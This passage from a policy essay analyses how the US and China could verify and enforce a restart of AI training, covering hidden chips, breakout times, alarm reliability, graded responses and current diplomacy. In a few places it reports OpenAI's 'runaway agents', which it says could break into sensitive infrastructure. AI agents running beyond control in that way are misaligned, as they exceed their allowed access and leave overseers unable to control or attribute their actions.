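A small percentage of the world's chips can also be a lot of hardware. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so 0.1% would be 200,000. At the rate assumed throughout, those chips could complete the trillion-weight example in about 17 days. That would seriously breach the MIRI draft's limits, but it would matter less under Plan A if the permitted models were already much more capable.

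*Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. An open race would make the same progress in about a year. The hidden project would be slower mostly because it would have fewer chips. The hidden project in the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 100 million working on AI research, or 200 times as many.

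The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing makes AI-driven progress about five times as fast. By the same rule, a project with 200 times less computing would be about 40 times slower, so a year's progress would take it 40 years. Leaked methods could reduce that to something over a decade. But the AI Futures Project's median estimate of the chips China could divert, before allowing for later detection, was 1.5 million. With that many, a year's progress would take 19 years, and leaks would shorten that as well.

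Governments could test these estimates by running a supervised project with only as many chips as a cheater might have. But its researchers would have to look for the methods that the agreement is meant to restrict, and they might create the danger they were supposed to measure.

### Breakout time after a restart

Breakout time is how long a side would need to gain a decisive lead after it starts to cheat or leaves the deal. A side that uses hidden chips may go unnoticed, but its progress is slow. If it instead expels the inspectors and uses all its declared chips, it will progress much faster, but everyone will know.

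A restart shortens both routes because the defector begins with better models. Suppose that when the halt began, reaching a decisive lead would have taken three years of racing. If permitted training has since made two years' worth of that progress, a defector has only one year's worth left.

New data centres shorten that remaining year. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates from the scenario's figures that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes progress five times as fast, a year's progress would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

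Nobody has data that could confirm this rule over such a large range. But the problem remains even under a much weaker rule. If ten times the computing only doubled the speed, a year's progress would take three months in 2033 and about three weeks in 2040.

Building more data centres under the deal therefore makes a fixed number of hidden chips less important but makes an open breakout more dangerous. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* leans towards holding hardware roughly constant at first and allowing slow improvements in algorithms. Governments could add data centres later if this worked badly, but they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones. The disadvantage is that algorithms, unlike hardware, can leak to hidden projects. Models that improve through larger training runs may also be easier to oversee than models that improve through new algorithms, because developers could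 keep the models' reasoning in readable text.

I think this is a good argument for delaying new construction until the two sides have tested their monitoring. The argument is weaker if inspectors have little idea how many chips are hidden, since better algorithms would then help an opponent whose computing power is unknown.

### Destroying what the deal built

Plan A is meant to solve the problem by making the hardware buildup reversible. In the interview Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo said that data centres built after the deal should be destroyed if the deal broke down. Any new race would then start from roughly the level of computing power that existed before the deal.

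The United States would put its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its homeland. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep working. Each country would keep in protected storage about as much computing power as it had before the deal.

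This threat would have to work quickly. Before anyone attacked, a defector might disable the shutdown mechanism, send troops to defend its data centres, or copy its latest weights to a safe place. A trillion-weight model fits on a single large disk. Destroying the hardware would not erase that copy or the research already published, so the two sides could only partly return to their old positions.

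A government also probably would not carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here the same fear would discourage the honest side from punishing a violation, because the defector could destroy the honest side's data centres in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides might also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robot industries, which would make up much of the economy by then.

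China would have another reason to hesitate. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, China has 20% of the world's computing power and the United States has 35%, but China has only a tenth as much as the United States in protected storage. If China punished an American violation by starting the destruction, its computing power could fall from more than half of the United States' to a tenth.

*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* suggests that reliable AI systems could eventually order the destruction of data centres without human approval. Automating the order would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the economy. Withholding the encrypted messages is a much better first response, because the chips can start again if the alarm proves false.

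States can also threaten sabotage without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate AI, and they think such projects are relatively easy to sabotage. That may be true of a large data centre in a known location, but the threat is of little use against a cluster that nobody has found.

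### Acting before breakout

An alarm helps only if detection and response together take less time than breakout. If a hidden project needs 20 months to reach breakout, and the other side needs four months to confirm an alarm and act on it, the alarm has to come in the first 16 months.

If inspectors have a 10% chance of exposing the project each month, their chance of exposing it within the 16 useful months is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. If better methods shorten the project to seven months, only three useful months remain and the chance falls to 27%. Deterrence requires a chance above one half under the payoffs set out at the beginning, so the same inspectors would deter the slow project but not the fast one.

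*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* gives a more general condition for deterrence: the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught must be greater than the gain from cheating.

Deterring cheating through detection assumes that the cheater wants to stay hidden and that the other side will penalize it if caught. A state that openly leaves the deal no longer cares about detection, so the other side has to respond fast enough to stop it. A government that doubts the alarm may not respond at all.

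### When an alarm is probably false

A government would often be right to doubt a single alarm. Suppose violations occur in 1% of periods, and the monitoring detects 90% of them but also gives a false alarm in 5% of periods without a violation. Out of 10,000 periods, 100 would contain a violation, and the monitoring would detect 90 of them. It would also give 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 periods. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, would be real.

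A second check with the same error rates would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first.

| Checks that all give an alarm | Real violations | False alarms | Chance that there is a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Three | 73 | 1 | 98% |

The independence of the six layers matters most here. A suspicious power reading and a whistleblower's report support each other much better than two readings from the same meter, because a fault that caused one false alarm would probably cause the other. A third country that wanted to wreck the deal could also plant matching evidence in several places.

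A government that acts only when all three checks raise an alarm would ignore 27% of violations. It should therefore investigate after one alarm and save its most damaging responses for cases with several kinds of evidence.

### Graded responses

The parties could agree beforehand on a series of responses that become more severe as the evidence improves. They might look like this:

| Response | When to use it | Cost if the alarm is false |
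|---|---|---|
| Questions and a request for more records | After any credible alarm | A few days of work |
| Extra reruns, interviews and a site inspection | The answers do not explain the alarm | Disruption and some risk to secrets |
| Short pause in large runs on both sides | A second independent check also gives an alarm | A few days' delay |
| Renewed halt | There is strong evidence, or one side refuses an inspection | Months of lost training |
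| Sanctions, then sabotage or destruction | One side has clearly broken the deal and will not stop | Economic damage and possibly war |

Scher and colleagues would likewise start enforcement with diplomacy and economic sanctions before using more forceful means to disrupt a project. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance, which would reduce the risk that one side mistakes a limited response for the start of a war.

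A cheater may refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat the refusal itself as a violation, so inspectors would not need to prove what was inside the building. But a government may have honest reasons to refuse, such as protecting military secrets, and such inspections have often caused disputes in nuclear diplomacy. Baker and colleagues also suggest that any monitoring system that can shut down chips should need approval from several parties, so that one side cannot use it to harm a rival.

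If each of the first three steps of a gradual response took two weeks, the two sides would reach a renewed halt after six weeks. That is acceptable if breakout takes 20 months, but too late if breakout takes two weeks. The pause should therefore come earlier when breakout time is shorter, even before the questions if necessary. A three-day pause would lengthen a five-week run by about 9%, which is a small delay in exchange for time to investigate. If the pause applied to both sides, neither could gain an advantage by inventing an alarm, although a side that was behind might still want to slow everyone down.

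A pause or halt would stop only the declared sites, so if the alarm concerns a hidden cluster, it would let that cluster catch up. Inspectors would do better to search sales records, interview staff and make unannounced visits while the honest side continues its approved runs and stays ahead.

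## Political obstacles between Washington and Beijing

No inspection system removes all doubt, so each government has to decide how much doubt it can accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced that decision in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, and every visit was also a chance to spy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements that no technical expert had worked out, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on security policy.

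Seismology could not settle how many inspections were needed, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose five of a year's 50 unexplained tremors are secret tests, and inspectors choose which tremors to investigate at random. Three inspections would have a 28% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. Under the payoffs set out at the beginning, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds one half, so seven inspections would be enough and three would not. But if only one tremor is a test, the chances fall to 6% and 14%, and even seven inspections would be too few. The right number depends on how much damage one secret test would do, and governments can disagree about that even when they accept the same measurements.

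The talks produced no comprehensive ban. The treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections, and both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years. An AI agreement could involve a similar compromise, limiting the huge training runs that are easy to see but leaving out reinforcement learning, which is much harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

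### Access that also helps a spy

In 2020, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman proposed an explanation of why arms control is so rare. As War on the Rocks summarises their account, a state needs enough access to judge whether its adversary is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. A deal is possible only if one side can safely give enough access to reassure the other, and for some weapons this is impossible.

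The problem is worst when a state cannot monitor its rival from outside and has to enter buildings where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, compare missile silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use, so satellites can count them. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the factory around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification, partly for this reason and partly because of disputes over export controls and commercial confidentiality.

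AI data centres are as conspicuous as missile silos, but the same cluster may serve customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector who wanted only to check the size of a training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings support national security work. A sealed room that protects a company's weights and training methods does not automatically protect these state secrets.

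War on the Rocks argues that in AI, easing one of these problems can worsen another. Suppose a site reports only its total FLOP for each day. A rival with good analytical tools could see when a large run began and ended, combine this with power use, satellite images and job advertisements, and estimate when the next model will be ready. Tools that make the daily totals better evidence of cheating also make them more revealing. The operator might then agree to report only monthly totals, which could hide small diversions that add up to a five-week run. Politicians who dislike the deal could point to that gap and demand more access, which would reveal more secrets.

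The cycle is plausible but not inevitable. A sealed room that gives one yes-or-no answer a month leaves a rival very little to combine with other information. The article proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected side can confirm what was collected, kept and disclosed, though it accepts that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. Engineers will find two other problems harder to address. A rival can store records and analyse them later with better AI systems, so the operator has to guess what the records will eventually reveal. Opponents of an agreement can also demand more certainty however good the equipment is.

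### What each side stands to lose

The United States is ahead in AI, so it would lose something even if a deal left the two countries level. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side in the AI talks with China. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) reports that he told CNBC in November that American laboratories must "maintain their substantial lead" because they protect the country against foreign AI. An equal cap on every training run would give up much of that lead, since the United States could no longer use its additional chips for larger runs. China worries that a deal fixing each country's share of computing at its present level would make its inferior position permanent, just as it builds up its own chip industry.

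A simple calculation shows when these interests leave room for a deal. Suppose the benefit of advanced AI is worth 10. The winner of a race takes everything, but racing carries a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. If both agree that the leader has an 80% chance of winning a race that avoids disaster, racing is worth 7.2 to the leader and 1.8 to the follower. An agreement that prevented the disaster would leave 10 to share. The leader would refuse an equal split, but both sides would gain from a deal that gave the leader between 7.2 and 8.2.

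That range is narrow. It disappears if each side loses secrets worth 0.6 to inspections, because the combined loss exceeds the total gain of 1. It also disappears if the follower is more optimistic. If China believes it has an even chance of winning, it will want at least 4.5, while the leader will still want 7.2. No division of 10 can satisfy both unless they put the chance of disaster above about 23%.

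*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that China has reason to be optimistic, since the American lead in models is perhaps eight months and China is ahead in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies. It argues that a rising power probably would not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it does not expect. A reply defending Plan A concedes that this would weaken the case for China to join, but adds that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. The side falling behind usually has more to gain from one. But both sides must want a deal at the same time, and each may think the other is falling behind.

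Even so, both governments have reasons to fear an uncontrolled race. Neither wants to be surprised by a much more capable rival model or to lose control of its own AI systems. They could also mistake an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on OpenAI's runaway agents. If such agents broke into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it had not ordered the attack.

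These shared fears make warnings easier to agree on than limits. The bargain in the War on the Rocks article requires each side only to declare large runs in advance and let the other monitor them. That would suit two governments that expect to keep developing AI and do not think a small lead will last. A government that expects its lead to become decisive would still refuse, because a warning would give its rival time to respond.

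### Export controls and the countries that host chips

Washington tries to preserve its lead mainly by controlling chip exports. On 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, it tightened those controls to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

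Export controls complicate a restart because they give Chinese buyers a reason to smuggle chips that might later be missing from China's declaration. They also encourage China to make more of its own chips. Bessent said that China was placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it can buy under licence, as it tried to build its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

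Beijing would almost certainly ask for looser chip export controls in return for inspections. That might be a reasonable trade, because every chip sold under an agreement would come with a record of its location and owner. Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. But if the agreement later collapsed, China would keep the chips and the United States would have given up part of its lead.

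China also has leverage through its mineral exports. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November. It also quoted the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Beijing badly needs to stop further American controls. An agreement on AI training would therefore be part of a much larger dispute, and either side might threaten to withdraw from the agreement to win concessions on minerals or farm goods.

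Countries that host chips would have to take part too. If a Chinese company trained a model on American chips in Malaysia, negotiators would have to decide which country's limit the run counted against. Malaysia would have to admit inspectors from both powers and might want something in return, such as guaranteed access to the models. If it refused to admit them, both powers could stop sending it chips, but the ones already there would keep working.

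### Military data centres

Each government would probably want to keep inspectors out of its military and intelligence data centres, but even a small exemption would be dangerous. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power. Exempting 5% of it would put 1.75% of the world's computing power out of inspectors' reach, and a hidden 1.5% could finish a large training run in 20 months.

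The parties could limit the exemption for military sites without looking inside the buildings. They could count the chips entering each exempt site, cap their number and put traffic limiters on the site's outgoing cables. Military sites could still improve models in small groups of racks, so the cap would have to be low. Keeping military work out of shared commercial clusters would also help, because a government that rents ordinary cloud services for its armed forces could otherwise claim secrecy for almost any building.

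So far the two presidents have reached only a vague understanding on military AI. After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, reports that China's foreign ministry was more cautious, and spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

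TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the agreement. The governments also have not defined what counts as a major military action. Human involvement could mean that an officer approves a whole operation or each strike within it. The agreement is broader than the one Xi made with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it applies to how armed forces use AI and does not limit how they train it.

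### Opponents at home

An American president could sign an agreement without the Senate's approval, but the next president could withdraw from it just as easily. A treaty would last longer but would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Trump has about two years left in office, and some of the verification equipment would take longer than that to develop, so Beijing would have to consider whether his successor would keep any deal he made.

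Trump has also spoken against the kind of rules a restart would need. VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation", although he told the summit in Shenzhen that the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations. His officials have disagreed in public about chips. After Bessent complained of delays at the Commerce Department, his own department and the National Security Council wrote the November export rule for it. Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia that month after confirming a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, which has made any concession on chips harder to defend.

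Some American politicians want much more restraint than Trump does. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her position might help a halt pass, but it could make a restart harder, because people who campaigned for a ban would see allowing training again as a retreat. A restart could therefore face opposition both from people who think it allows too much and from people who think it gives away America's lead.

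The Chinese government leaves less room for open opposition, but some of its leading advisers reject slowing AI development. DonanımHaber's Turkish report on a Hong Kong forum, *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, describes their response to calls for restraint from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, put development first and wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with their own interests.

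Gong's suspicion has some merit. A company at the frontier can benefit from a rule that slows everyone, because it keeps its lead and saves the cost of racing. Amodei's September plan would also have companies in democratic countries agree on standards first and leave coordination with authoritarian states until later. Beijing could reasonably see that as a request to obey rules its competitors had written. The Chinese experts were open to working with the United States on safety, and their alternative includes some useful elements of a deal, such as compulsory incident reports and safety standards like those in aviation. But none of this would limit the size or number of training runs.

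### Who decides what is allowed

Even if both governments wanted a deal, they would still need a way to decide which training to permit. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* mainly objects that Plan A covers in great detail how to make computing visible and destroy it if the deal fails, but barely covers how to settle a disagreement before then. The essay discusses an episode from the scenario in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators consider the method safe, but American regulators want it banned. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban on both sides.

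According to the essay, governments will hesitate to put their economies at each other's mercy under such an arrangement. A nuclear attack shows up clearly on radar, but experts would argue about whether a new AI method was dangerous. A government could therefore use the threat of destruction in a dispute that had little to do with AI safety. The essay contrasts Plan A with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength.

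Plan A's team says it debated how much structure to include and believes it made the right choice, though it would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. It argues that even without one, open research and mutual deterrence would be a significant improvement on the present. That is a fair defence of the outcome the plan aims for, but it does not answer the essay's point that governments may refuse to sign something so open-ended. The trade comparison is weaker than it looks, however, because powerful states can abandon a procedure when they dislike its results. The World Trade Organization's appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. A formal rule would therefore reduce the bargaining without ending it.

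The dispute over continual learning shows how three possible rules differ. Under a mutual veto, which the MIRI draft uses for medium-sized runs, the side that wants less training always wins a disagreement, so the American objection would prevail. Each government could block runs it considered reckless, but it could also block its rival's runs out of self-interest, especially if it was behind and wanted time to catch up. The rival would then retaliate, and soon neither side could train much.

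Automatic thresholds would take most of these decisions away from politicians. For example, the FLOP cap might double after 12 months with no unresolved alarm if the best models had stayed below an agreed score. Companies could plan around such a rule, and a government could not withdraw permission because of a trade dispute. However, nobody can write thresholds for methods that do not exist yet. Continual learning might need little extra computing and stay within every limit, yet it would undermine safety tests that assume a model stays the same after release. The two sides would also return to their original argument over numbers, because they would have to agree on the thresholds before they knew much about the models.

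A joint council could consider new methods as they appeared. If it had equal numbers of Americans and Chinese, it would often deadlock. If it had four of each and three members from elsewhere, those three would decide every serious dispute, and neither power seems likely to give them that authority over its most valuable industry. A council would be more acceptable if its powers were limited to deciding questions of fact, such as whether a run had exceeded its cap, and ordering short delays while it investigated.

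The most workable rule is probably to let runs go ahead automatically if they use known methods and stay below the cap, and to require both governments' consent for any new method. A refusal would lapse after, say, six months unless the objecting government renewed it and gave the council its technical reasons. The council would settle disputes about measurements. A government could still renew its objections indefinitely, but it would have to keep explaining them to experts from the other side. The two presidents would then have to decide only the hardest cases.

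### What the two governments have agreed so far

The official talks have not approached any of these questions. Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who defended the talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That public argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it could also make officials in Beijing wary of the talks.

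The first session on AI took place in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Including AI in the trade talks gave the discussions an established channel and senior negotiators, but also tied them to the tariff truce.

Trump made clear before his summit with Xi in Washington that he did not want a slowdown. He posted that superintelligence, the term he prefers to AI, would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed that China agreed. Xi was more measured and called for AI to remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

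The summit then produced two commitments, to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official versions side by side, and they match closely except in what they call the dialogue. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's State Council calls it the AI Dialogue. The White House maintained that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The difference is trivial, but negotiators will find it hard to agree on when a model counts as "frontier" if they cannot publish one name for a meeting.

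The next exchange was due in November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to discuss how to evaluate advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command. A Chinese preview of the agenda, published on Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed grading AI risks, deciding which incidents each side must report, and giving more countries a voice. Neither the speech nor the preview mentioned checking how much AI training the other side was doing.

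UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, then gave 27 November as the agreed date for the AI dialogue. It remains unconfirmed whether the delegations met that day and what, if anything, they said about verification. The Shenzhen summit a week earlier had produced only the understanding on military decisions and, according to the Chinese account, a pledge to cooperate more on AI.

Observers of the talks expect little more for now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to hold discussions, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations allow. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch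 up. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also reports his more hopeful view that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

### Smaller steps

The incident channel is the closest thing to a first step. For it to work, according to the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo, each government would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and assign technical staff to the job. The Chinese preview goes further and calls for reporting deadlines and consequences for failing to report.

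None of this would verify any training. But a restart would also need agreed definitions, officials who know their counterparts, and a quick way to ask about suspicious activity. The channel would also show whether each side reports incidents that embarrass it. OpenAI's runaway agents would have been a good test. If Washington had told Beijing about them before the press did, Beijing would have had some evidence that Washington would report such incidents.

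Shared guidelines would require little more from either government. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would fit Bessent's plan to compare testing practices, and neither side would have to reveal a model. For a restart, though, a rule tied to release would miss models that companies use only internally, which may be the most capable ones. The guidelines would be more useful if they also defined a training run, explained how to count FLOP in reinforcement learning and specified the records an operator should keep. Companies could start keeping those records before any treaty required them.

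Joint technical trials would begin to show how well the verification equipment works, which diplomats cannot settle. American and Chinese engineers could build a small sealed room together and use it to check the training of a public model, whose weights would not be worth stealing. One team would hide violations and the other would try to find them. If the equipment caught all of 29 varied violations, the engineers could be 95% confident that it would catch at least 90% of violations of the same kind. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 1%, they would also need about 300 honest runs without a false alarm. With small models, the trials might take only a few months.

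A joint trial of the verification equipment would not prove that it could withstand a government with years to prepare, and each side might save its best attacks for later. Export rules could also obstruct the trial, because showing a foreign engineer how a controlled device works can count as an export. Still, both countries would see the same results, so neither could dismiss them as the other's propaganda.

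The most ambitious of these steps would be a trial inspection at one data centre in each country. The United States and the Soviet Union set a good precedent in 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk. They were trying to settle the measurement dispute that had held up the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which came into force in 1990.

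In a trial of AI inspections, each government could offer a list of ten ordinary commercial sites with older chips and let the other choose one. The visitors would count chips, trace cables, install a traffic limiter and rerun a sample of the work, and the hosts would check what the visitors' equipment recorded. The trial would show how long an inspection takes, how often honest records fail to match and how much the visitors learn by accident. It would reveal much less about inspecting frontier laboratories or military sites, where the secrets are more valuable and the hosts have more to hide.

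A joint technical trial seems the best of these to try first. It could take place in a third country, it would put no government secrets at risk, and either president could approve it without a treaty. Trump might present it as compatible with American leadership, because it would limit nobody's training. If the equipment failed, the two sides would find out before relying on it.
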